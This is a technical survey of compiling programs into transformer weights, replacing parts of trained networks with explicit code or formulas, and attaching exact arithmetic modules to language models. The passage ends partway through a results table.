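Attention can only average, so Tracr needs an extra step to count the w tokens that a head selects. It makes the head attend to the start token as well, and gives the start token the value 1 and all others 0. The average is then 1/(1 + w), which a feed-forward block converts to w. A program that sorts distinct numbers uses this to count, for each number, how many are no larger. That count is the number's place in the sorted list, and a second head moves the number there.

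Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to test interpretability tools on networks whose workings are known, not to make AI systems more reliable. The networks it produces only run the program they were compiled from.

### Programs with loops

A Tracr network has a fixed number of layers, so it is awkward to repeat a step as often as the input requires. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language and compiler for transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. A program can therefore contain a loop and specify when to stop.

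One such program computes parity. Each position stores a parity bit, which starts as the input bit, and a flag for whether it has finished. Only the first position starts finished. In each layer, an unfinished position checks whether its left neighbour has finished. If so, it combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit and sets its own flag. For the input 1 0 1, the parity bits after two layers are 1 1 0, and the final 0 means the string has an even number of 1s. A string of length N takes N − 1 layers.

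ALTA also shrinks the lookup tables. Tracr's tables have a hidden unit for every combination of values, while ALTA's have one for every rule in the program. A rule can leave out most variables. Suppose a program recognizes 1,000 five-letter words, with each letter in its own variable. A table of all combinations needs 26⁵ hidden units, or about 12 million, while a table of rules needs only 1,000.

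ALTA can express the carry algorithm from the running example. Shaw and colleagues wrote an addition program that takes N + 2 layers for numbers of up to N digits, so adding 30-digit numbers takes 32 layers. They tested the compiled network on samples of numbers with 1 to 50 digits, and every answer was right.

They also compiled a program for SCAN, a test in which a system turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program parses the command into a tree, then walks through the tree to write the actions. The compiled network solved every example in the dataset. It needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units, although its variables allow more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values. But the program breaks the task into very small steps, and the longest commands take up to 512 layers.

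### One network for every program

Tracr and ALTA normally produce a new network for each program. An interpreter is a fixed network that can run many programs, because it takes the program as part of its input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for one. The input contains both instructions and memory, and the output becomes the next input.

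This machine has only one instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts the number in memory cell A from the number in cell B and jumps to instruction C if the result is zero or less. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough for any computation. For example, to add 3 to 5, a program can subtract 3 from an empty cell, which gives −3, and then subtract −3 from 5. The design uses ten layers for each instruction.

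#### Percepta's interpreter

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a faster interpreter that the company Percepta announced in March 2026. The interpreter runs WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions into which programmers can compile languages such as C. It is a transformer with 7 layers, a width of 36 and 18 attention heads per layer, so each head has only two dimensions.

The input for calculating 3 + 5 contains instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. The network carries these out one by one and writes at most five tokens for each. It can't edit tokens it has already written, so it finds the current contents of memory by looking back through them. It finds the next instruction by summing all the past changes to the instruction counter. An attention head averages the changes, and the network multiplies the average by the number of tokens.

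An ordinary attention head compares each new token's query with every earlier key, which takes a million comparisons per head after a million tokens. If the keys are two-dimensional, they are points in a plane, and a query is a direction in that plane. The best match is the point farthest in that direction, which is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. A suitable data structure can find this point in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, or about 20 steps for a million keys.

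An informal rebuild of the system, which austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, describes, shows how memory addresses fit into two dimensions. Address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a search for address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. In a search for address 3, for example, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The rebuild credits the speed-up to this single peak, which lets a search close in from both sides, more than to the convex hull. Lookups were 35 times faster with 50,000 entries.

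Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, or at least 6,000 instructions per second at five tokens per instruction. The interpreter ran a Sudoku solver that solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes. These speeds are high for a transformer, but processors normally carry out billions of instructions per second, so the same solver would run far faster outside the network.

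Percepta demonstrated program execution but presented several other ideas only as plans, such as training large models with two-dimensional heads, pairing the interpreter with a slower general model, and adding new compiled abilities to a model over time. The original post contained no code or weights, but later that month Percepta published software that it describes as compiling programs directly into transformer weights.

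The rebuild is some independent evidence that the design works. An AI system wrote it in a day and a half, working only from the post. It has 12 instructions and 964 compiled weights, and its output matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test program. It is much smaller than Percepta's system, so it doesn't confirm the speed of the full version.

#### Loom

*Loom* (Turkcan, April 2026) presents an 8-layer looped transformer that supports 22 kinds of instruction. One table of 155 × 1,024 numbers holds the program, its data and the instruction counter, with room for a program of up to 928 instructions. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction and takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running. The network has about 4.7 million weights, 99.9% of which are zero.

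The first layer fetches the next instruction, and the second and third read the data it needs. The fourth does the arithmetic, the fifth writes the result to memory, and the sixth and seventh choose the next instruction. Loom needs only one arithmetic layer because it turns every operation into a subtraction. It adds a number by subtracting its negative, and it copies a number by subtracting zero.

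This subtraction is exact because, for any whole number t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 when t is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs can therefore test whether a whole number reaches a threshold without any approximation. Each bit of the result stands for a power of two, P, and its value depends on D, the difference between the two numbers when only that bit and the lower ones are counted. The bit is 1 if D is at least P or is from −P to −1. For 2 − 5 and P = 4, D is −3, so the bit is 1, which matches −3 written in eight bits, 11111101. Turkcan proved that the method works for numbers of any fixed bit length and also checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

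Loom takes about 10 milliseconds per instruction on a gaming graphics card. A version of the game Snake needs about 84 instructions per move, or 0.8 seconds. A simple 3D shooting game needs about 500 per screen update, or 5 seconds. Turkcan also ran Loom on a reprogrammable chip, where an instruction took 0.3 seconds and the reported test was to increase a single number by one. In software, Loom passed all 111 tests of its instructions and of compiled C programs.

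Loom comes with a conventional interpreter that skips the transformer and gave identical results on every program tested. Turkcan recommends it for interactive use because it is faster. For someone who only wants the right answer, this is a strong argument against putting the program into weights at all. The rebuild of Percepta's system suggests one reason to do so anyway, which is that training might be able to send error signals through the program to the learned parts of the network around it.

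### Where the limits come from

Tracr needs a maximum input length because it gives every position its own dimension and works out all possible values in advance. In Loom, the limit is the size of the table. ALTA's addition program avoids a fixed limit by referring to positions relative to each other, such as "one to the left", but the number of layers then grows with the number of digits.

One-hot encodings use up width quickly. Storing a ten-digit number as a single categorical variable would take 10¹⁰ dimensions, so a program has to handle it digit by digit. Tracr also reserves space for each variable in every layer, even if the program uses it only once. Binary encodings are much smaller. Loom encodes each of its 1,024 column addresses in 10 dimensions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modified ALTA so that a yes-or-no variable takes one dimension instead of two.

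Compressing a compiled network into fewer dimensions by training can change how it works. Lindner and colleagues froze the weights of compiled networks and trained only a matrix that compresses the residual stream. The program that computes the fraction of x's ran as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but it encoded target positions differently from the source code. Its accuracy was therefore no longer evidence that it followed the compiled program.

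Softmax never gives an unselected position a weight of exactly zero, so small errors remain after each step and can build up over thousands of steps. Loom's eighth layer removes them by rounding every stored value within 0.1 of 1 or −1 to that number. Percepta's lookup is limited by the precision of stored numbers, because the right address scores only 1 higher than its neighbours, while the scores themselves grow with the square of the address. Single-precision numbers can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, so neighbouring addresses could start to tie at around address 4,000. In double precision this would happen at around 90 million. Many language models use a coarser format called bfloat16. It can represent every whole number only from −256 to 256 (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026, *LM2*).

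A compiled network can also fail silently when an input breaks its assumptions. Loom uses eight-bit numbers from −128 to 127, so 100 + 100 gives −56. If a program uses an invalid memory address, attention picks some other column and the program continues with the wrong value. The instruction that searches memory for a value returns a mixture of two addresses if the value occurs twice. A programmer can read about these restrictions in advance, but someone still has to check that the inputs satisfy them.

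None of these networks can use language. The circuits in a language model often make some next tokens slightly more or less likely, which RASP cannot express because its selectors contain only 0s and 1s and its programs map an input to a definite output. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr, and no one knows how to write such a program by hand. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models and compilers, also lists small programs and a narrow range of operations as limits of the field.

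Attention that suits exact programs may also be worse at learning language. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained language models whose attention heads return only the most recent exact match to a query. Transformers with such heads can simulate an idealized computer, and a computer can run them efficiently. The largest model, with 834 million parameters, performed about as well as an ordinary transformer slightly more than half its size. Brösamle regards the training method as a first attempt, so the gap may shrink. Percepta restricts its heads differently, to two dimensions, and Tzamos leaves open how much this would limit a large model.

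### What a construction can prove

A working construction proves that the architecture can run a rule exactly within stated limits. For instance, ALTA's addition program shows that a transformer with a finite set of weights can add numbers of any length if it can repeat its layer often enough. So if a trained transformer of this class fails on 30-digit sums, the architecture is not the reason.

Compiling a program into a transformer's weights doesn't show that training would find the same weights. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. The networks could in principle have learned the program that passes a parity bit from left to right, but they failed on strings with more 1s than any in the training data, as if they had counted the 1s and looked up whether that count was even. The counting program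 has 31 rules to the left-to-right program's 7, but it needs only one layer. Training seems to have favoured fewer layers over fewer rules. On SCAN, transformers with up to 256 layers in both the encoder and the decoder also did poorly on the hardest tests.

Networks did learn the left-to-right rule when the training data included the program's intermediate results at every layer. Shaw and colleagues explain this with a theorem. They call a set of rules minimal if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an answer on the training data. With intermediate results as training targets and a penalty on large weights, the compiled weights of a minimal program are a local optimum, meaning that changing any one of them slightly increases the loss. For addition, training data with numbers of up to three digits is enough for the minimal program to work at any length. The theorem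 does not guarantee that training reaches this optimum. An engineer who can supply the intermediate results also already has the program and could compile it instead of training a network.

A similar problem came up in the rebuild of Percepta's system. Before compiling the weights, the AI system tried to train the same kind of network to execute programs. The network learned to fetch both numbers for an addition but struggled to add them. At best, it got 39 of 50 test runs completely right.

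Showing that a compiler can write a transformer's weights does not show that those weights would improve a working model. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models took the compiler's place: given a game's description and source code, they chose a strategy and wrote the weights of a small network to play it. One network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. However, every model scored higher when it wrote its strategy as ordinary code.

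Adding a compiled module to an existing language model is harder than building a network around the module. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026), RASP and Tracr assume a transformer that doesn't rescale its residual stream, but current language models rescale it before every step. The scaling factor can vary more than 250-fold, so a value stored as 1 is read as a different number, and the compiled program's exact thresholds stop working unless something cancels the scaling.

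## Replacing parts of a trained network with an explicit description of them

A compiler turns a program into weights, but to replace part of a trained network, an engineer has to work out from the weights what the part computes. Researchers have done this for curve detectors in an image network, for small networks that do arithmetic, and for some of the attention heads in language models. They mostly wanted to test their descriptions, so they checked whether the substitute behaved like the original. Few of these checks show whether the substitute is more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

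### The substitute-and-retrain proposal

The informal proposal to rebuild a network piece by piece, mentioned earlier, starts with a large network that nobody fully trusts. Interpretability tools produce a description of each part, such as "detects wheels". Engineers then build a new component to match each description, which can be a piece of code or a small model that imitates a person doing the same job. A component for cars, for example, would take the positions of windows, wheels and car bodies from the components below it and output where a car is likely to be. Engineers can also insert only a few new components, retrain the rest of the network around them to recover lost performance, and repeat.

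The proposal lists several problems. Interpretability tools can't yet describe every neuron well, and the right level of detail is hard to choose. If each description covers a tiny step, such as "outputs 1 if both inputs are 1", the rebuilt network should perform as well as before, but people will understand its overall behaviour no better. If each covers a large part, people can follow how the parts combine, but a description is more likely to miss something that affects performance. A network may also rely on concepts that people don't have, in which case they could copy its individual steps without knowing what the steps are for.

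Another problem is that a separate model for every part would make the system far larger. The author suggests training one large network to imitate the assembled system, but that network would also be a learned component, so its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs would again be uncertain.

According to a comment on the proposal, if several formulas fit a component's behaviour equally well, an engineer can compare them on inputs outside the region that the training data covers. Large differences there are a warning that the component may be extrapolating unsafely.

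### Hand-written curve detectors

The author's first suggested experiment was to take the best-understood image networks, replace as many parts as possible, and measure how much accuracy drops. One of these networks is InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of its neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Each neuron takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in a 5 × 5 grid of positions. The large positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, so the neuron responds most strongly when the simpler detectors respond to pieces of curve along that shape.

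*Curve Circuits* rebuilt the circuit that produces a network's curve detectors. Edge filters feed line detectors, and detectors for lines and simpler curves feed the final curve detectors. One of the researchers chose the weights without looking at the originals. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but many are rotated copies of others, which reduces the amount to explain about 50-fold.

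The researchers then showed both sets of detectors artificial images of curves. The hand-written neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to colour and texture. *Curve Detectors* reports that the learned neurons detect curves regardless of brightness, texture and colour. Some of this robustness may come from the many smaller weights in the learned circuit, whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain. The hand-written detectors might therefore be less reliable than the learned ones on photographs with unusual colours, even though people can read every weight in them.

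The list of neurons to replace was also incomplete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a layer's activity into many separate features, to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones.

Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If an engineer replaced it with a perfect detector of cat faces, later layers would lose information about cars. Connections between such neurons are even harder to describe, because if two neurons each respond to five things, there are 25 possible pairs to consider. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

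### Addition on a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

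The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. Each number a becomes an angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is called the frequency. A full turn brings the angle back to where it started, just as adding 113 leaves the remainder unchanged. The first step converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles. The attention and feed-forward steps then combine these, using two identities from trigonometry:

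cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step scores every possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)) for each frequency w the network uses and taking a weighted sum of the results. If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum.

One frequency would not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. For 100 + 20 and k = 14, the correct answer 7 scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If they are weighted equally, 7 scores 5, while 15 scores about 1.4 because two of the cosines for 15 are negative.

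Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing 433 of the 512 feed-forward units with simple formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3%, and accuracy didn't change. When they then kept only the terms for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 77%. In another test, they split the network's output scores into waves and removed all but those five frequencies. This removed about 95% of the frequencies and lowered the loss by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised the loss sharply.

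Removing these waves probably helped because they were not part of the algorithm. Early in training, the network memorized its examples, and the memorized answers were spread across many frequencies. A penalty on large weights later removed most of this memorization but apparently left some traces. The stripped-down network follows the trigonometric rule more closely than the trained one, so it is an idealizing replacement that performed better than the original.

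The gain was tiny in absolute terms because the network, with a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, already gave the right answer a typical probability of about 0.9999998. Earlier in training, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the full network's loss on held-out pairs stayed flat while the loss of the stripped-down version began to fall. The network already contained part of a general rule, but memorized answers still dominated its output. An engineer who knew the five frequencies could have extracted the rule early, though the researchers identified those frequencies from the finished network.

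The experiment could not test reliability under distribution shift. The network has one token for each number from 0 to 112, so it can't receive a larger number, and the held-out pairs were the same kind as the training pairs.

### Recurrent networks turned into Python

Working out the trigonometric algorithm took a lot of manual effort. MIPS, the 2024 method mentioned earlier, automates the step from a trained network to Python code for small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a memory vector from step to step. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes MIPS as converting the network into a finite-state machine and then looking for formulas that capture the machine's behaviour. A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input.

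Such a conversion could reduce a network that adds two binary numbers to two formulas. If the network reads the numbers from right to left, it only has to store the carry. Suppose its memory vectors form two clusters, one for "carry" and one for "no carry". A program can replace the clusters with 1 and 0. Two carry states and four pairs of input bits give a table with eight entries, which the two formulas summarize. If a and b are the input bits and c is the current carry, the digit to write is (a + b + c) mod 2, and the next carry is 1 if a + b + c is at least 2 and 0 otherwise.

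This replacement could also improve reliability on long inputs. A memory vector can drift a little at each step and end up between the clusters after hundreds of steps, but a stored 0 or 1 can't drift. However, if the network learned a wrong table entry, the program would contain the same mistake. Extending the method to transformers and larger networks remained an open problem for its developers.

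### Attention heads as Python programs

Hayes and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of every head in GPT-2, TinyLlama, Llama-3B and BERT while these existing language models processed simple stories from the TinyStories collection. The models had up to 3 billion parameters. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, received a summary of each head's patterns and wrote a Python function to predict them from the text. It could revise each function once after seeing that function's best and worst predictions. Producing the library of 1,664 programs, one per head, cost about $150.

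The overlap between a predicted pattern and the real one is the sum of the smaller of the two weights for every pair of positions, divided by the sum of the larger weights. If a head gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. For GPT-2, the average overlap with the best program in the library was 69% in the main analysis and 61% in the appendix.

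The best program for an attention head was one written for a different head in 95.8% of cases in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama. The library of programs therefore works more like a set of common patterns than a set of explanations of individual heads.

The programs replace only the attention pattern, while learned matrices still determine what information the head moves. Because a program takes only the text as input, it needs no interface to the residual stream. But it also can't use anything that earlier layers have computed, unless the code can derive the same thing from the text.

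Hayes and colleagues started by replacing the heads that had the best overlap. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. It is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so a 16% rise is like going from 10 options to 11.6. They measured this on TinyStories, the same kind of text they had derived the programs from.

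A control experiment in which the researchers deleted the heads in the same order, instead of replacing them, makes the result less impressive. In TinyLlama, deletion did no more harm than replacement until about a quarter of the heads were gone. The researchers think many of the easiest heads to describe are attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token and contribute little. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion at every level tested, which is better evidence that the programs capture something the models use.

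The modified models also answered multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce their scores. Hayes and colleagues call this a test of out-of-distribution generalization. That is true for the programs, which they derived only from simple stories, but the result doesn't show that the modified models handle unfamiliar questions better than the originals. Deleting heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each benchmark had 200 questions, so the standard error at 50% accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, and small losses would be hard to detect.

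### Decompiling transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did the reverse of what a compiler such as Tracr does. They trained small transformers in the usual way, then converted each entire network into a program in a dialect of RASP.

The method first rewrites the network without simplifying it, giving each route that information can take through the layers its own variable. The rewrite is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the rescaling of the residual stream. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network produced a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network produced one of more than 16 million lines.

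The second stage removes every line that has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "key equals query". Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to equivalent three-line programs, which compute each character's share so far and give the most common one the highest score.

Another extracted program handles brackets nested up to four deep and outputs which symbols may come next. It computes what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. The program allows an opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of the start token. It allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing ones, and it allows the string to end if the two are equal. After "(()", the shares are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4.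 The difference between the first two is 1/4, which is less than 4 × 1/4, so either kind of bracket may follow, but the string can't end.

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested length generalization on inputs of 51 to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the network's output at every position that mattered on at least 90% of inputs of up to 150 symbols.

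| Type of task | Handled longer inputs? | Tasks | Successful decompilations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

Many of the networks that handled longer inputs turned out to contain short programs, which directly supports the length generalization conjecture. The match with theory isn't perfect, since five of the networks that handled longer inputs did not yield a program. Decompilation can fail for technical reasons. For brackets nested up to three deep, for example, it failed because the rescaling could not be made linear, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve.

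The method offers little to an engineer who wants better reliability, because it extracts programs from networks that already handle longer inputs but not from those that fail on them. The extracted programs are easier to inspect than the networks, but there are few errors for them to correct. Huang and colleagues also tried matching the networks on training lengths alone. This produced programs for some of the networks that had failed on longer inputs, but these programs may not match the networks' behaviour beyond the training lengths. They therefore don't explain the failures, and they aren't guaranteed to perform the task correctly on longer inputs. Other networks yielded no program, even on lengths where they performed well.

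The researchers do not expect whole language models to reduce to short programs, because the training data are too varied. They think a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, but they haven't tested this.

### An equation in place of an encoder

A substitute can also reproduce a network's internal vectors without reproducing the steps that lead to them. Some networks have an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which turns those vectors into the output. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced entire encoders with one equation:

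encoding = W × (f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for an element, such as the letter Q, and each r is a vector for its position, such as "first". The operation ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. For f = (2, 1) and r = (1, 3), the result is a table with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). The sum contains one such table per letter, so QM and MQ get different encodings. People choose the form of the equation and the set of positions, but training fits W, b and all the vectors to the encoder's outputs, so the substitute is only partly hand-specified.

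They tested the equation on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. The most successful version described each position by its distance from both ends of the list. Given encodings from this equation, the decoder still produced a completely correct output for 97% to 100% of test lists on average, depending on the task and the type of network. A version that ignored order did badly on these tasks, so the result isn't merely due to the formula's flexibility.

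The test lists had the same lengths as the training lists. Lists of up to six letters have 21 combinations of distances from the two ends. A seventh letter creates combinations with no fitted vector, so the equation can't encode a longer list without a further rule for making position vectors.

McCoy and colleagues also used an equation to approximate the internal vectors of seven language models, and replacing the vectors with these approximations left the models' behaviour largely unchanged. They studied one of the models, GPT-OSS-20b, in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. By changing the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could make the model behave as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for some new combinations. For example, it could encode sentences with "scientist" as the subject even if the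 word was never a subject in the fitting data. This is a mild shift, and the test was whether the equation still matched the model, so an equation that passes will also reproduce the model's mistakes on the new sentences.

### Stable circuits and unfamiliar images

Before replacing anything, an engineer would like to know which learned parts are likely to fail. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, looked for signs of this in the circuits of image classifiers, but did not replace any parts. For each type of object, such as dogs, they extracted the circuit a classifier uses for photographs and the one it uses for another style, such as cartoons, and measured how similar the two are. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same object minus the average for different objects. If the same-object similarities are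 0.9 and 0.7 and the different-object similarities are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

The score was tested on 48 classifiers that differed in architecture, training method and settings, using PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each classifier trained on three styles and was tested on the fourth, and the score used only the three training styles. The rank correlation between the score and accuracy on the new style was 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings. Accuracy on held-out images in the training styles was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. On two larger datasets, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79. When the score used circuits from only one training style, the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52 across the datasets and similarity measures, so the method needs examples of more than one kind of input.

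Training methods that improve both stability and accuracy could explain part of the correlation, but not all of it, because the correlation was still 0.89 or higher among classifiers trained with the same method.

The score could help an engineer choose between networks or find object types whose circuits change a lot between styles, but it can't show that a stable circuit is correct. For example, a circuit that adds properly but ignores every digit after the tenth may work the same way on 10-digit and 30-digit sums, and it will get the longer ones wrong. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a high score is not evidence that a particular prediction is right.

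### Faithful copies and correct rules

If a circuit loses carries after the tenth column, replacing it with code that copies it faithfully doesn't make the system more reliable. The copy may still be a useful first step, because a person can read the code, find the line that stops after ten columns and change it. The corrected code is an idealizing replacement.

Replacing a learned circuit with a corrected version can cause errors in later layers, which adapted to the original circuit's output. Suppose the learned circuit outputs 0.8 instead of 1 for a carry, and a later unit computes ReLU(x − 0.5)/0.3, which turns 0.8 into 1. If the replacement outputs 1 for a carry, as a programmer would naturally write it, the later unit outputs about 1.67, and the network's answer may be wrong even though the replacement meets its specification. This problem was largely absent in the modular addition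 case because the formulas replaced units near the end of the network, and only linear steps followed.

In another control, Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern for a head that mainly attends to the first token. Replacing only 5% to 10% of the heads this way raised perplexity by more than 1,000%, much more than deleting the same heads did. These programs were deliberately wrong, so an idealized version of the right pattern should do less harm. Still, deleting a part can be safer than replacing it with a poor description.

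Learned curve detectors respond somewhat more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colours. A programmer might regard this as a flaw and leave it out of a hand-written replacement, but later neurons may use it to find the edges of objects.

Retraining the rest of the network, as the informal proposal suggests, could repair such mismatches, but it wouldn't necessarily make the network rely on the new part. If other parts of the network can still add ten-digit numbers, training on ten-digit numbers doesn't favor the substitute, and the retrained layers may not use its output. Nanda et al. and Hayes et al. didn't change the surrounding weights, so their experiments don't show how well retraining would work.

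The usual measure of success, agreement with the original network, also rewards a replacement for copying the network's errors and penalises it for correcting them. Suppose the network gets 40% of 30-digit sums right and the carry algorithm gets all of them right. They would agree on only 40% of the sums, so the carry algorithm would fail a test that requires 90% agreement. A perfect copy of the network would pass, despite getting 60% of the sums wrong.

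Most of the experiments used inputs similar to those the researchers had derived their descriptions from. Huang and colleagues also tested inputs three times as long as those in training, but they measured agreement with the network. To find out whether a replacement improves reliability, researchers would have to check the outputs of both the original and the modified network against the correct answers on shifted inputs.

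## Exact calculators built into pretrained language models

Replacing part of a trained network can disrupt the layers that adapted to it. An alternative is to add an exact mechanism and leave most or all of the existing weights unchanged. Researchers have mainly tried this with arithmetic, where they can compare the outputs with correct answers instead of with the original network. The designs differ in how the numbers reach the mechanism, what determines when its output is used, and how much of the system is trained.

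### Modules that write part of the output

In Neural Comprehension, a 2023 system by Weng and colleagues, a compiled module connects to the language model through the text. The module reads the tokens written so far, such as "364425 − 216582 =", and computes the next digit of the answer. At each step, the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score between 0 and 1, while the module gives one token a score of 1 and all others 0. A switch multiplies the module's scores by 1 or 0. The system then writes the token with the highest score, which is the module's token whenever the switch is on.

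Tracr compiles the modules from short programs, so they need no training. A person or a large language model can write these programs. Given a description of the task and a few examples, the language model writes 20 candidate programs, and a tool keeps those that get the examples right. A program can pass a few examples and still be wrong, so someone has to check the rule it implements.

Weng and colleagues tested addition, subtraction, parity and reversing a sequence, with 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 40 digits. For comparison, they fine-tuned T5, an older language model from Google, on problems with 10 to 20 digits. T5 did worse on problems shorter or longer than those. Large models given a few worked examples in their prompt did well up to about ten digits. Prompts that made GPT-3.5 write down every carry worked for longer numbers too, but needed far more computation. The compiled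 modules, which were not trained on problems of any particular length, were close to perfect at every length.

These problems were bare calculations, so the system had almost nothing to interpret. Word problems were much harder. Weng and colleagues tested three language models, with up to 130 billion parameters, on addition and subtraction problems from GSM8K-Hard, a set of school word problems with large numbers. On problems that mixed the two operations, the modules raised average accuracy from 9.3% to 22.2%. Each model's score on these problems is a multiple of 1/18, which suggests that there were only 18 of them. On problems that needed only addition, the average rose from 18.8% to 21.2%, and the best model scored 43.8% with or without the modules. Since the modules add and subtract correctly, most of the remaining errors probably came from setting up the wrong calculation.

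Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, point out that hand-written rules decide when a module takes over, and they question whether this approach has any advantage over running ordinary code. Weng and colleagues answer that modules also work with models too small to write code, and that the modules slow the system down by only 1% to 3%. They also found that adding modules for unrelated tasks rarely reduced accuracy. But a module can only write its result into the text, so the model can't use the number in an internal step before it writes anything.

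### Learning to fill in a calculator's inputs

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, put a calculator inside the network. They kept all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and inserted a module with 17 million trainable weights after the first layer. They call it the Integrated Gated Calculator. It runs once, at the point where the user's message ends, and has three parts:

- The input mapping uses attention to find the tokens that describe the calculation. It outputs a probability for each operation and, at each digit position, a probability for each possible digit.
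- The calculator takes the most probable operation and digits and computes the exact result.
- The output mapping adds the result to the internal vectors of the tokens that the model writes next. A learned gate for each token controls how strongly.

The calculator runs on every message, and the gates serve as the router. If a message contains no arithmetic, they can stay near zero and leave the text unchanged. This worked on the non-arithmetic tasks that Dietz and Klakow tried, although those were easy to tell apart from the arithmetic.

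The input mapping can't learn from wrong answers alone. Suppose it gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.6 when the correct digit is 8. A small change to its weights might lower this to 0.59, but the calculator would still use 3 and the answer would be just as wrong, so training has no signal for how to adjust the weights. Dietz and Klakow therefore labelled each training example with the correct numbers and operation, and trained the input mapping to predict these labels. They trained the output mapping as usual, on the text the model should have written.

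How numbers were aligned inside the module also affected how well it learned. Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. The fourth digit from the left is therefore always the first digit of the second token, but the position of the units digit within its token depends on the number's length. The module learned well when Dietz and Klakow aligned numbers on the left, but often did no better than ordinary fine-tuning when they aligned them on the right, as people do on paper.

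The module was tested on the arithmetic problems in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The problems use numbers of up to five digits and follow a fixed format, such as "What is 324 times 87332?" The baseline was the same Llama model without the calculator, with the same number of trainable weights and the same training data.

| Operation | Without the calculator | With the calculator |
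|---|---|---|
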